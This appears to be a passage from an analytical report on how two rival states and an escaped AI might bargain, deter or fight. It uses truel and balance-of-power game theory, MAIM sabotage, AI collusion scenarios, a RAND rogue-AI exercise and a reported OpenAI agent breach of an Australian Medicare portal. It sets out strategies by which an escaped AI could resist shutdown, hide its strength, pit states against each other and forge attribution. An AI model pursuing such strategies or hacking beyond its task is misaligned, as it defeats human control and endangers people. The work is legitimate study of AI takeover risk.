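Powell's model also allows for a third party that benefits from the fighting. An AI might benefit from a long war if both states were too busy to look for its servers. It would then have little reason to prevent the war or to help either side win quickly.

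### Keeping both states guessing

An AI that wanted peace between the states might be able to impose it. In *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003), the political scientist Timothy Crawford examines how a third party can restrain two rivals by leaving each unsure whom it would support. Earlier sections described a pivot that profits from a quarrel by selling its help. An AI in the same position could instead keep the quarrel from becoming a war, perhaps to protect its servers, which are in both countries.

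Suppose the AI will join one side if the states fight, and that its help decides the war. Winning is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −15 and peace is worth 0. A state gains by attacking only if it thinks the AI is more than 60% likely to take its side. If both states agree that the chances are between 40% and 60% each way, neither attacks. If losing is worth −40, the AI has more room, because a state now needs to be more than 80% sure. (These figures are illustrative.)

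The AI's ambiguity fails to deter an attack if the AI seems too likely to side with one state. For example, an AI that has just escaped from the home state may seem 90% likely to help the rival, which gives the rival a reason to attack. Ambiguity also fails if the states disagree about which side the AI would take. If each privately believes that it has a 70% chance of the AI's support, then with a defeat worth −15 both have a reason to attack. This mistake is easier to make when the AI is vague, because each government can interpret what it says in its own favor.

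Some states will fight even if they expect the third party to oppose them. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) studies a defender whose ally, the protégé, is in a dispute with a challenger. If the defender promises too much support, the protégé may become reckless, but if it promises too little, the challenger may attack. The defender can try to manage both risks with a "straddle strategy", which leaves both parties uncertain whether it will help. This sometimes works, but it always fails against a challenger that would rather fight than back down.

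Zagare and Kilgour's example of failure is Britain before the First World War. In 1912 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to promise France that Britain would fight Germany or to promise Germany that it would not. In 1914 Britain hoped to deter Germany while restraining France and, indirectly, Russia. Zagare and Kilgour classify Germany as a determined challenger, so British ambiguity could not have stopped it. Bismarck's 1879 alliance with Austria, which was meant both to discourage a Russian challenge and to encourage the Austrians to settle with Russia, worked better. By 1881 Germany, Austria and Russia belonged to the same league.

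Zagare and Kilgour's illustrative payoffs can show what would happen if the AI half-promised to protect the home state against a determined rival. If the rival makes a demand, the home state gets 2 by conceding at once, 4 by holding firm with the AI's help, and 0 by holding firm without it. It therefore holds firm only if it thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to help. If the AI keeps that likelihood below 50% to restrain the home state, the rival also learns that the home state will concede. The rival then makes the demand, because it gets 10 from the concession and only 4 from the status quo.

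A firm promise by the AI to fight for the home state would deter the rival, but the home state has to believe it. When the AI has to act on the promise, it prefers abandoning the home state (a payoff of 2) to fighting (1), unless the home state would then break with it altogether (0). This fits Zagare and Kilgour's finding that a firm commitment works only if the protégé can credibly threaten to leave. The home state could make that threat if the AI still depended on its power stations. An AI with its own electricity would have less to lose by breaking its promise.

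*Deterrence theory* prefers this model to Crawford's because it captures the trade-off more fully and follows from the assumptions of Zagare and Kilgour's wider theory. But Crawford usefully adds that a pivot has more influence when the two rivals have no other strong allies. An AI might have that influence over two isolated states, but probably much less over two with powerful allies.

An AI could therefore play this role if its help would decide a war, both states thought it might join either side, and both would rather back down than fight without it. The AI in the strait would struggle to meet the second condition because it has already rebelled against the home state. It could try to compensate by promising to oppose whichever state attacks first. That might deter both states better than ambiguity would, but a state that felt protected might take more risks short of an attack. The AI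 would also have to convince both states that it could tell who had started the fighting.

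## The view that the three-way contest will not arise or will not last

On this view, two states and an AI will not face one another for long enough to make threats and offers, although the other views assume they will. Threats may mean nothing to the AI, or it may become more powerful than both states within weeks. The states may wreck each other's AI projects before an AI escapes. Or each state may lose control of an AI of its own, and the two AIs may prefer to deal with each other. These are separate arguments, and some are hard to reconcile.

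### An AI that threats do not reach

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* puts the first argument most bluntly: no promise of retaliation can coerce an uncontrolled AI, and the usual signals between adversaries may be irrelevant to it. If the AI does not consider what it could lose at all, the three-way contest never begins, because the AI is then more like a moving hazard between two states that can bargain only with each other.

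An AI that weighs losses but is very hard to hurt seems more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a superintelligent AI would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any aim. An AI that works to avoid being switched off is treating it as a loss. The same reasoning should apply to a less capable AI that can plan ahead.

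The states may have no threat to make against the AI that is smaller than deletion. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that restraint in war often depends on the two sides being alike. Each spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its servers may be in the middle of a human city, where an attack on them would kill people. Goldstein borrows Schelling's idea of a focal point, a conspicuous stopping place such as a river or the line between ordinary and nuclear weapons, which enemies can respect without a treaty because each expects the other to respect it. Without focal points, Goldstein thinks a war between people and AI could escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it. He models this as a stag hunt, and with his numbers each side should fight a limited war only if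 it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

He also suggests a remedy from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers to be destroyed if the AI attacks that city. In the strait, the home state could announce that it would destroy a particular server hall if the AI attacked its main port. An AI with copies elsewhere would survive, but it would lose computing power, which it presumably values.

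The three-way contest can continue even if the AI is hard to hurt. Being hard to hurt weakens two of the six threats that mutual deterrence needs, namely each state's threat against the AI. The AI can still trade with either state, and the states can still refuse it chips and electricity. The contest can last as long as the AI needs something that only a state can supply.

### Too weak, then too strong

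The three-way contest may not last long. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power, because much weaker systems pose little risk and much stronger ones would have essentially no reason to bargain with humans. He describes the range between as wide, but an AI that improved quickly could still cross it in a short time.

The earlier strengths of 45 for the home state and 40 for the rival give a rough idea of how short. The AI's help can change who wins once its strength passes 5, and it can beat both states together once its strength passes 85. Getting from 5 to 85 takes just over four doublings. If the AI's strength doubles every four months, the triangle lasts about 16 months. If it doubles every week, the triangle lasts about 29 days, which is hardly enough for two hostile governments to agree on where to meet. (The figures are illustrative.)

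The states may also attack before the AI reaches that point. Goldstein uses the standard bargaining model of war introduced earlier, in which two sides divide something worth 1 and fighting would destroy a share *d* of it. A side with a chance *p* of winning expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and the other side expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). When *p* is about to change, there may no longer be a deal that both sides prefer to war.

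Suppose the two states act as one side, control of the strait is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of the value in both years. The AI has a 20% chance of winning now but would have a 90% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year to the states, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, the AI can give them at most 1 this year, and next year it will be strong enough to hold them to what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.08, so the states do better by fighting now, whatever the AI offers this year. The AI could promise them more next year, but by then it would have no reason to keep its word. With these illustrative numbers, peace is possible only if the AI's chance of winning next year is no higher than 65%.

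Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift like this. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may be able to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change. Some compromises are difficult because they would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker at once, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger.

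The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Goldstein notes that a multiple-choice test score is weak evidence of an AI's chance of victory, that no war between people and AI has ever been fought, and that many people may assume an AI could never be more than a docile tool. Suppose the states think they have a 70% chance of winning, the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, and war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. War then looks worth 0.56 to the states and 0.48 to the AI. These add up to more than 1, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

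*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If people can stop an AI only before it becomes superintelligent, they have reason to hurry, and so does an AI that expects this. Each side may then want to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. The paper calls this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe.

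Both analyses have people on one side and AI on the other, and adding a second state could delay the conflict. The rival might welcome a fight between the home state and its AI, and the home state, knowing this, might put off attacking. Delay would prolong the three-way contest but also give the AI more time to grow.

The best reply to this second argument is that military strength depends on more than intelligence. An AI with forty patrol boats needs factories to get more, however intelligent it is. The triple-risk paper itself mentions a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor, close to Shulman's, that an escaped superintelligence could send its source code to governments with little to lose. An AI that did this would still need a partner. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper also cites, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting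 a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, an AI could be far more intelligent than both governments and still have to take their missiles into account. The three-way contest would then last years rather than weeks, though missiles are less useful against an opponent with no capital city to target.

### Sabotage before anything escapes

The third argument is that states will prevent the three-way contest by stopping one another from building a superintelligent AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state builds such an AI and controls it, that state may dominate the others, and if it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Rivals have reason to stop the project either way. They can corrupt the software while the AI is in training, cut the power, or bomb the data centre. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.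 *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In a later defence of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that capable states would not passively let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks similar reasoning would apply if they swapped places. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States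 would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%.

These are one researcher's guesses, but separating the claims shows where the argument is weakest. Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from hacking a data centre, through killing researchers, to exploding a nuclear weapon high above the country to destroy its electronics. China is much more likely to carry out the milder attacks than the severe ones, but the milder ones may not be enough. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

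Critics also doubt that anyone would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. An AI project can grow one server hall at a time, with no clear point at which it becomes intolerable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and concludes that it does not yet meet them.

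Delaney answers the objection about red lines with the example of Russia, which is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. A state could also begin with small attacks and let their severity show how worried it was. That seems reasonable between governments that watch each other closely, but it is less reassuring if officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, which the triple-risk paper says is likely while they have no experience of it. The paper also says it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research, but that a state might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

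A more basic problem is that sabotage might prevent the most powerful AI systems but not the one in the strait. That AI runs drones, patrol craft and cyber tools. It is dangerous but not a superintelligence, and the home state could have built it without a project large enough to alarm the rival. Sabotage could even prolong the three-way contest. If the states keep destroying the largest data centres, an escaped AI will find it harder to grow, and it may remain for years strong enough to matter but too weak to win alone.

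Where MAIM does work, it mostly delays AI development. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it causes a six-month delay. He thinks a longer peace would depend on each state being able to verify that the other was not secretly building a superintelligence.

### When the AIs deal with each other

The last argument is that even if an AI escapes, it may not be the only one. Two states in an arms race will probably build similar systems by similar methods, so if one loses control, the other may soon do so too. The three-way contest would then last only until the second AI escaped.

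*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes one way the contest could end. In one of its two endings, the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems both have goals that nobody meant to give them. They arrange what looks like a peace treaty, under which both countries rely on a jointly designed successor. The successor is supposed to serve both peoples, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' own goals and later kills almost everyone. Because each government trusts its own AI to negotiate, the two AIs can settle matters between themselves, and neither has to play the states against each other or choose a patron.

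Goldstein's reasoning about focal points suggests why two AIs might find it easier to deal with each other than with people. Both need computing power, and both can be copied or switched off, so each can make offers or threats that the other understands. But this is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because an AI that does not weigh costs would be as poor a partner for another AI as for a government.

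The main reply is that one AI could do better by informing on the other. Suppose a plot between AIs has a 60% chance of success if nobody informs, and that success is worth 10 to each of them, so that keeping quiet is worth 6. An AI that informs gets a reward worth 4, and an AI that keeps quiet while another informs gets nothing. Each should keep quiet only if it is more than two-thirds sure that nobody else will talk. With two AIs, each of which thinks the other 95% likely to keep quiet, the plot holds. With ten, the chance that the other nine all keep quiet is only 63%, so each does better to inform. (These figures are illustrative.)

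That calculation assumes that each AI decides independently. But ten copies of one model might all keep quiet or all inform, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in a single attack in July 2026. Goldstein therefore proposes building AI systems with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate. He cites Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members can act together. He also proposes giving each AI a strong national identity, perhaps with some legal rights, so that it identifies with an existing state instead of with other AIs.

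Informing also depends on the government believing the AI and rewarding it. The AI has to trust that it will not be deleted anyway once the government has the information. The government may doubt a warning that the enemy's AI is plotting, because a disloyal AI might invent the same warning to start a war.

The other ending of *AI 2027* shows that betrayal between AIs need not protect both states. The American system stays obedient, but the Chinese system betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources of space. This is another case of recruitment, in which the American AI recruits the Chinese one on its government's behalf. If more AIs mean more chances to betray, the contest may come to have four parties rather than setting AIs against people, and each government would have to watch its rival, its rival's AI and its own.

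## How strength is divided and who must act first

The five views differ first on how strong each party is. To the two states, an AI looks like a useful partner if it is weaker than both of them and a common enemy if it is stronger than both. The order of moves also matters. Zagare's games fix that order in advance, but in the strait each party decides when to act, and whoever attacks first may leave itself vulnerable to the party it did not attack.

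Theorists model differences in strength in two ways. In a truel, or three-way gunfight, the parties differ in how well they shoot, while in balance-of-power games they differ in resources, which they can seize or give away.

### The worst shot has the best chance

*Triple Duel* describes the classic puzzle, in which three men hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. They draw lots once to decide the order, then take turns firing single shots until only one is alive. Each may aim at whomever he likes. Here, the 100% shooter represents the home state, the 80% shooter the rival and the 50% shooter the AI. A hit represents an attack that puts another party out of the contest.

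Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* finds that the weakest player should waste its shots until one of the others is dead. As the weakest player, the AI therefore waits while the states fire at each other, then gets the first shot at the survivor.

Half the time the home state fires before the rival and kills it. The other half, the rival fires first and hits four times out of five. The home state therefore wins this duel 60% of the time and the rival 40%. Against the home state the AI gets only one shot, so its chance is 50%. Against the rival, which sometimes misses, its chance is 5/9. The overall chances of survival are:

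- home state: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%
- rival state: 0.4 × 4/9 = 17.8%
- AI: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 5/9) = 52.2%

Much of the AI's advantage comes from the fixed order. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral study a version that picks the next shooter at random before every shot. The AI can no longer count on the first shot in the final duel, so it does better to fire at the home state from the start. It still has the best chance of winning, at 36.2%, but the rival is close behind at 34.8%, and the home state has 29.0%.

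### Why the states' pact breaks down

In the fixed-order version, suppose the two states agree to shoot the AI before each other. The home state moves first. If it kills the AI, the rival then fires at the home state and hits 80% of the time, leaving it a 20% chance of survival. If the home state breaks the pact and kills the rival, it faces a single shot from the AI and has a 50% chance of survival.

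The rival is no better off going first. If it fires at the AI and hits, the home state's next shot kills it, so it can survive only if it misses the AI, which happens 20% of the time. If it fires at the home state instead, its chance of survival is about 36%. These figures are illustrative. Each state wants the AI destroyed but wants the other state to fire the shot.

The pact might hold if the states could agree on what happens after the AI is gone. If the home state cares only about surviving, it should shoot the AI when it thinks the rival is more than 37.5% likely to hold its fire for good afterwards. That is less trust than it would need in a close ally, but the rival wants the strait and would be facing a fleet that had just used its best shot.

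If the shooter is picked at random each time, the states no longer have to agree on who goes first, but the pact still has a problem. Amengual and Toral rule out alliances, but they calculate everyone's chances for each choice of targets, including those a pact would require. The table gives the chances of survival when the AI always fires at the home state.

| | Rival aims at the AI | Rival aims at the home state |
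|---|---|---|
| **Home state aims at the AI** | Home 43.4%, rival 48.1%, AI 8.5% | Home 24.2%, rival 54.1%, AI 21.8% |
| **Home state aims at the rival** | Home 48.3%, rival 28.8%, AI 22.9% | Home 29.0%, rival 34.8%, AI 36.2% |

If both states keep the pact rather than break it, both are much safer and the AI's chance falls from 36.2% to 8.5%. But each state gains about five or six percentage points by aiming at the other, whether or not the other keeps the pact. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone would not be enough.

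### Firing at the same time

A joint strike would mean neither state has to go first, but it may not remove the weakest side's advantage. *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971) found that when all three players fire at once, the worst shot still has the best chance of survival in many cases.

With the same three accuracies, suppose each side aims at its strongest opponent. The home state is certain to kill the rival in the first round but survives that round only 10% of the time. The AI is the only survivor 90% of the time, the home state is the only survivor 5% of the time, and nobody survives in the remaining 5%.

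If both states fire at the AI instead, it is destroyed at once. They then fight each other, and the home state survives 10% of the time and the rival 50%. Both do better than without the pact. But the home state could raise its chance to 45% by firing at the rival while the rival was aiming at the AI, and the rival could raise its own to 90% by doing the same to the home state. These figures are also illustrative. A joint strike therefore removes the dispute over who attacks first, but it also gives each state a chance to attack the other while the other is aiming at the AI. The home state would want the rival's ships well away from its own before attacking the AI.

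### When the AI overtakes a state

The two states can both end up targeting the AI without any pact. According to *Truel in the Sun* (2020), an account of Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams's 1997 article "The Truel", a player who cannot pass should fire at the opponent it would less want to face alone. As the AI improves, first one state and then the other will prefer to aim at it.

Ferguson gives an example, originally from the economist Martin Shubik, with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% and a shooter chosen at random each turn. Here the home state has 80% accuracy, the rival 60% and the AI 40%. Toral and Amengual's formulas in *Distribution of winners in truel games* show how the outcome changes with the AI's accuracy. AI accuracies other than 40% are illustrative.

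| AI's accuracy | Who aims at the AI | AI's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Neither state | 13% |
| 40% | Neither state | 37% |
| 59% | Neither state | 47% |
| 61% | Home state | 30% |
| 79% | Home state | 36% |
| 81% | Both states | 21% |
| 100% | Both states | 26% |

The AI's chance rises until it overtakes the rival in strength, then drops by 17 percentage points because the home state now considers it the more dangerous opponent. The chance drops again when the AI overtakes the home state and the rival also turns on it. Both states then target the AI, but neither has promised the other anything, and they will fight each other as soon as the AI is destroyed.

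An AI that understood this would try to keep its strength just below the weaker state's, or at least appear to. In another of Ferguson's games, the players choose their accuracies in turn before the shooting starts. The first chooses 50%, the second 100%, and the third just under 50%. The third player's chance of winning is about 42%, compared with 25% for the first and 33% for the second. An AI may be well placed to choose last, because it could add or conceal software faster than a state could build ships.

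Weakness is not generally an advantage, as the first row of the table shows. It helps only when the weakest party is good enough to finish off whoever survives the fight between the others. Amengual and Toral also imagine a tournament between players whose accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When each shooter is chosen at random, the best shots win most often. With four players the best shots do worse, and the most frequent winners have an accuracy of around 45%. So if each state lost control of an AI, there would be four parties, and being the strongest could be a greater handicap.

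The truel also assumes that a shooter is equally likely to hit either opponent. An AI with copies in five countries may be much harder to eliminate than a navy. A state might therefore aim at its rival even after the AI became the greatest danger, because it had a better chance of hitting the rival. The two states would then take longer to join forces against the AI, perhaps until it was too strong for both of them.

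### When nobody shoots

All the truels described so far end in a fight because each player wants to be the only survivor. Mutual deterrence is possible only if every player prefers to hold fire.

*Quantum two and three person duels* notes that the reluctance to fire is clearest when all three are perfect shots. If the home state kills the rival, the AI's next shot kills the home state. Either of the others would face the same result if it fired first, so all three can hold fire indefinitely when ammunition is unlimited and there is no final round. According to *Truel in the Sun*, Kilgour and Brams considered it a fairly robust finding that unlimited ammunition may make cooperation more stable.

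A known final round changes this. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies three players who never miss and know how many rounds there will be. They want above all to survive, and after that prefer as few surviving opponents as possible. Even though they put survival first, somebody fires in every version of the game. The last player to shoot in the last round has no retaliation to fear, so it kills someone. Its likely victim expects this and shoots earlier. If the players take turns and there are at least two rounds, all the shooting happens in the first two rounds and exactly one player survives.

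The moment when the AI becomes unbeatable would serve as a final round in the strait, just as a date in a treaty could, for the reasons given in the previous section. An uneasy peace is more likely to last if nobody can tell when, or whether, any side will become unbeatable.

Bossert and colleagues find that when three players who never miss fire simultaneously over several rounds, nobody survives in equilibrium. All three can survive if they have an enforceable agreement not to shoot. Even without enforcement, they have some reason to keep the agreement. If one player cheats and kills another, the remaining two kill each other in the next round, so the cheat gains nothing from a lone attack. The prospect of retaliation would also be a deterrent among three heavily armed parties, provided the survivors could still fire back.

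How much each party values a shared peace also matters. In the earlier example, the accuracies are 100%, 80% and 50% and the firing order is fixed. Suppose being the only survivor is worth 1, death 0, and a lasting standoff some value *v* in between. If any shot would start the usual fight, the home state holds fire when *v* is more than 0.5, the rival when it is more than about 0.36, and the AI when it is more than about 0.33. (The values are illustrative.) The most accurate party is the most tempted to break the peace, so the home state, rather than the escaped AI, might be the hardest to deter. In the extreme case, where each party cares only about its own survival and not about whether the others survive, nobody has any reason to shoot first.

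Holding fire could hurt the AI if it gained nothing from a standoff. In the recent paper *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the game ends if all three players pass in a row, and everyone then gets nothing. In one equilibrium, the two stronger players pass, and the weakest has to shoot at one of them because a standoff is worth nothing to it. The strongest then has the best chance of surviving. This equilibrium requires both stronger players to act before the weakest, and the usual equilibrium, where they fire at each other, is also possible. In the strait, an AI whose servers keep running during a standoff is already getting something it wants, so the states could not force it to shoot this way.

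### Whom each party would rather see survive

When all three players are perfect shots, strength matters less to who survives. In the game of Bossert and colleagues, each player also prefers one opponent's survival to the other's. If two players would each rather see the third survive than each other, the third is the only survivor of any turn-taking truel (three-way duel) with at least two rounds.

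If each state would rather coexist with the AI than with its old enemy, the AI survives. This fits the first view, but the AI survives because the states hate each other, not because it negotiates well.

Suppose instead that each state would rather see the other survive than the AI. The AI probably fears the home state more than the rival, because the government that built it has the strongest claim to delete it. The home state and the AI then both prefer the rival to each other, so only the rival survives, despite the two states' shared dislike of the AI. The home state might do better to give the AI less reason to fear it before seeking the rival's help.

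### Paying to survive

A party in a real contest can give boats, money or territory to an opponent, whereas a gunman cannot give away part of his accuracy. Balance-of-power games allow for such transfers. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that leaders want more resources but also want to make sure that their countries survive. Wagner worked on the same problem in *The theory of games and the balance of power* (1986), as did Niou, Ordeshook and Gregory Rose in 1989. According to *Balance of Power and System Stability*, all of them call a system stable if every state can guarantee its own survival. They call it resource stable if every state can also keep what it has.

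In an illustrative game, the home state has a strength of 120, the rival 100 and the AI 80, for a total of 300. Any group with more than half the total can take everything from the rest. A party with exactly 150 is safe but cannot beat the other two together. Each party wants more strength but puts its own survival first.

The states threaten to destroy the AI and divide its strength of 80 so that each ends up with 150. Neither would accept less than 150, because the other could then destroy it. The AI can save itself by giving 30 to the home state before they attack, which leaves the home state with 150, the rival state with 100 and the AI with 50.

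The home state now has as much as it could have hoped to gain from the attack, without fighting. If the rival still wants to destroy the AI, the two states must agree how to divide its remaining 50. Any share for the home state would take it past 150, and it could then destroy the rival. The rival would insist on taking all 50, so the home state would have no reason to help. The rival and the AI cannot attack the home state, since together they have only 150.

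All three survive, so the system is stable in the first sense, although the AI has lost more than a third of its strength. It could have transferred strength to the rival instead, but it would have had to give up 50 to bring the rival up to 150. The protector that requires the smallest transfer is the strongest party, which in the strait is the state that the AI rebelled against. With the strengths of 45, 40 and 15 used earlier, transferring 5 to the home state would be enough.

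The AI's transfer of 30 to the home state also protects the rival, which gives up nothing. If the home state and the AI had threatened the rival first, the rival could have protected itself by transferring the same 30 to the home state. The rival and the AI each gain if the other makes the transfer, so both may wait, and the one under the more immediate threat will probably have to make it.

This peace depends on an exact balance. If the AI gives the home state 31 by mistake, the home state has 151 and can destroy the other two. If the AI gives the right amount but then grows by 20, the home state's 150 is less than half of the new total of 320, and the rival and the AI could defeat it. No government could measure military strength this precisely, and an AI's strength may be especially hard to measure. The game is better evidence that a well-placed gift can split a coalition than that the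 resulting peace would last.

### What an AI could transfer

The AI can most easily transfer the fleet it took. Each patrol boat it returns weakens the AI and strengthens the home state at the same time, as the game requires. The home state can count the boats as they come in, so it doesn't have to trust the AI much. Control of servers or power stations would work similarly.

Software is different because the AI can give it away and still keep a copy. In the example, a weapon design that adds 30 to the home state's strength takes it to 150, but the AI still has 80 and the rival 100. Their combined 180 can still beat the home state. To match them, the home state would need a gift that adds 60, twice as much as before. The AI loses nothing by copying software, so it might well prefer to give that. But the home state would have to check the software for anything the AI had hidden in it.

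Knowledge of the rival's weaknesses might be the AI's most tempting offer to the home state, but it can lose its value quickly because the rival may repair a flaw once someone exploits it. Continuing services, such as running the home state's air defences, are closer to promises than transfers, because the AI could stop providing them the next day.

### Which divisions favour which view

In the truel, everyone else shoots at the strongest party, while in the transfer game the threatened party gives it resources. The difference is whether there is time to make a transfer. In a slow crisis, the AI could hand back boats and make the home state its protector. In a fast crisis, it would do better to fire at the home state or wait for the rival to do so.

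As before, the AI is best placed to be the pivot when the two states are close in strength and both are stronger than it is. In the truel, it must also be strong enough to defeat the weakened winner of a fight between them. This division of strength also favors recruitment, but the AI has a reason to stay out of the fight for as long as it can.

The states are more likely to form a common front once the AI is stronger than either of them but not stronger than the two combined. Each state then has its own reason to target the AI, whereas earlier they would have to keep a pact that each could profit from breaking. If the AI can beat both of them together, it is too late to unite, and the contest ends as predicted in the fifth view.

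Mutual deterrence requires the sides to be closer to equal in strength, so that whoever fires first can expect the survivors to destroy it. Everyone must also value the standoff a good deal, and it must have no foreseeable end. The states might manage this between themselves, but it is harder with an AI that is growing stronger, because any equality with it would be temporary.

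## Whether a state can tell its rival from its rival's AI

The rival in the strait cannot tell whether its old enemy ordered the attack on its radar stations or the AI acted alone, whereas everyone in a truel can see who fired. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and whether a government ordered it.

The two states can unite against the AI only if both believe it acted alone. The home state usually knows whether it gave an order, so the hard part is convincing the rival. A rival that suspects a trick will not give the home state access to networks it may have just attacked.

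The AI may gain from this confusion. It has the home state's boats and probably knows its codes, so it can attack in the home state's name while forging little. As long as the rival blames the home state, the AI avoids punishment and the two states do not unite against it. The home state can also exploit the confusion by ordering an attack and claiming that the AI acted alone. Only a state that has lost control of an AI, or can pretend that it has, can use this excuse.

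Misplaced blame also weakens deterrence. A home state has less reason to hold back its own forces if it expects to be blamed for whatever its AI does, and the AI has less reason to refrain from attacking if it expects another party to be blamed.

### Officials who did not know who had attacked

The Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025, put American officials and analysts in almost this position. The 50 participants, in groups of 11 to 14, included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The groups ranged from one with a single government participant to one made up entirely of officials and staff. Each session lasted two hours, and participants played cabinet members, as in Cyber Surprise.

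In the first turn, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

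In the first turn, participants favoured different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

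Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close help, so a wrong guess would do lasting damage. A group that chose confrontation in the first turn would have needed China's help a week later.

Participants also had reason not to wait for proof of who was responsible, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. But they looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

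In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI and to work with other countries, including China. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for discussing a rogue AI. Participants in one session pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. In that case, a government that received a message apparently from the other government would have to consider whether the AI had written it.

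RAND ran only four sessions and made small changes to the scenario between them. All the players were on the American side, so the exercise could not test whether the Chinese government would have believed the Americans or agreed to help. The scenario also settled the question of blame within a week, which might never happen in a real crisis. The exercise is decent evidence that American officials would want to know who was responsible before deciding whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner, but much weaker evidence that a partnership would follow.

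The AI in the exercise also never communicated, and participants had to guess its motives. The AI in the strait talks to both governments, so it could confess to the attack or accuse the home state of ordering it. It could prove that it took part by giving details only the attacker would know, but proving that nobody had told it to attack would be much harder.

### The Medicare breach

The real break-in at the Australian health portal did far less harm than the attack in the exercise. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

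Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings and left a small test file there. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
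|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw and take the portal offline |
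| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses it with reporters in New York |

Australia's own systems missed the break-in, and the government found out only because OpenAI emailed it 84 days later. Albanese said that investigators would examine why the systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between its own discovery and the email to "validating and investigating the facts".

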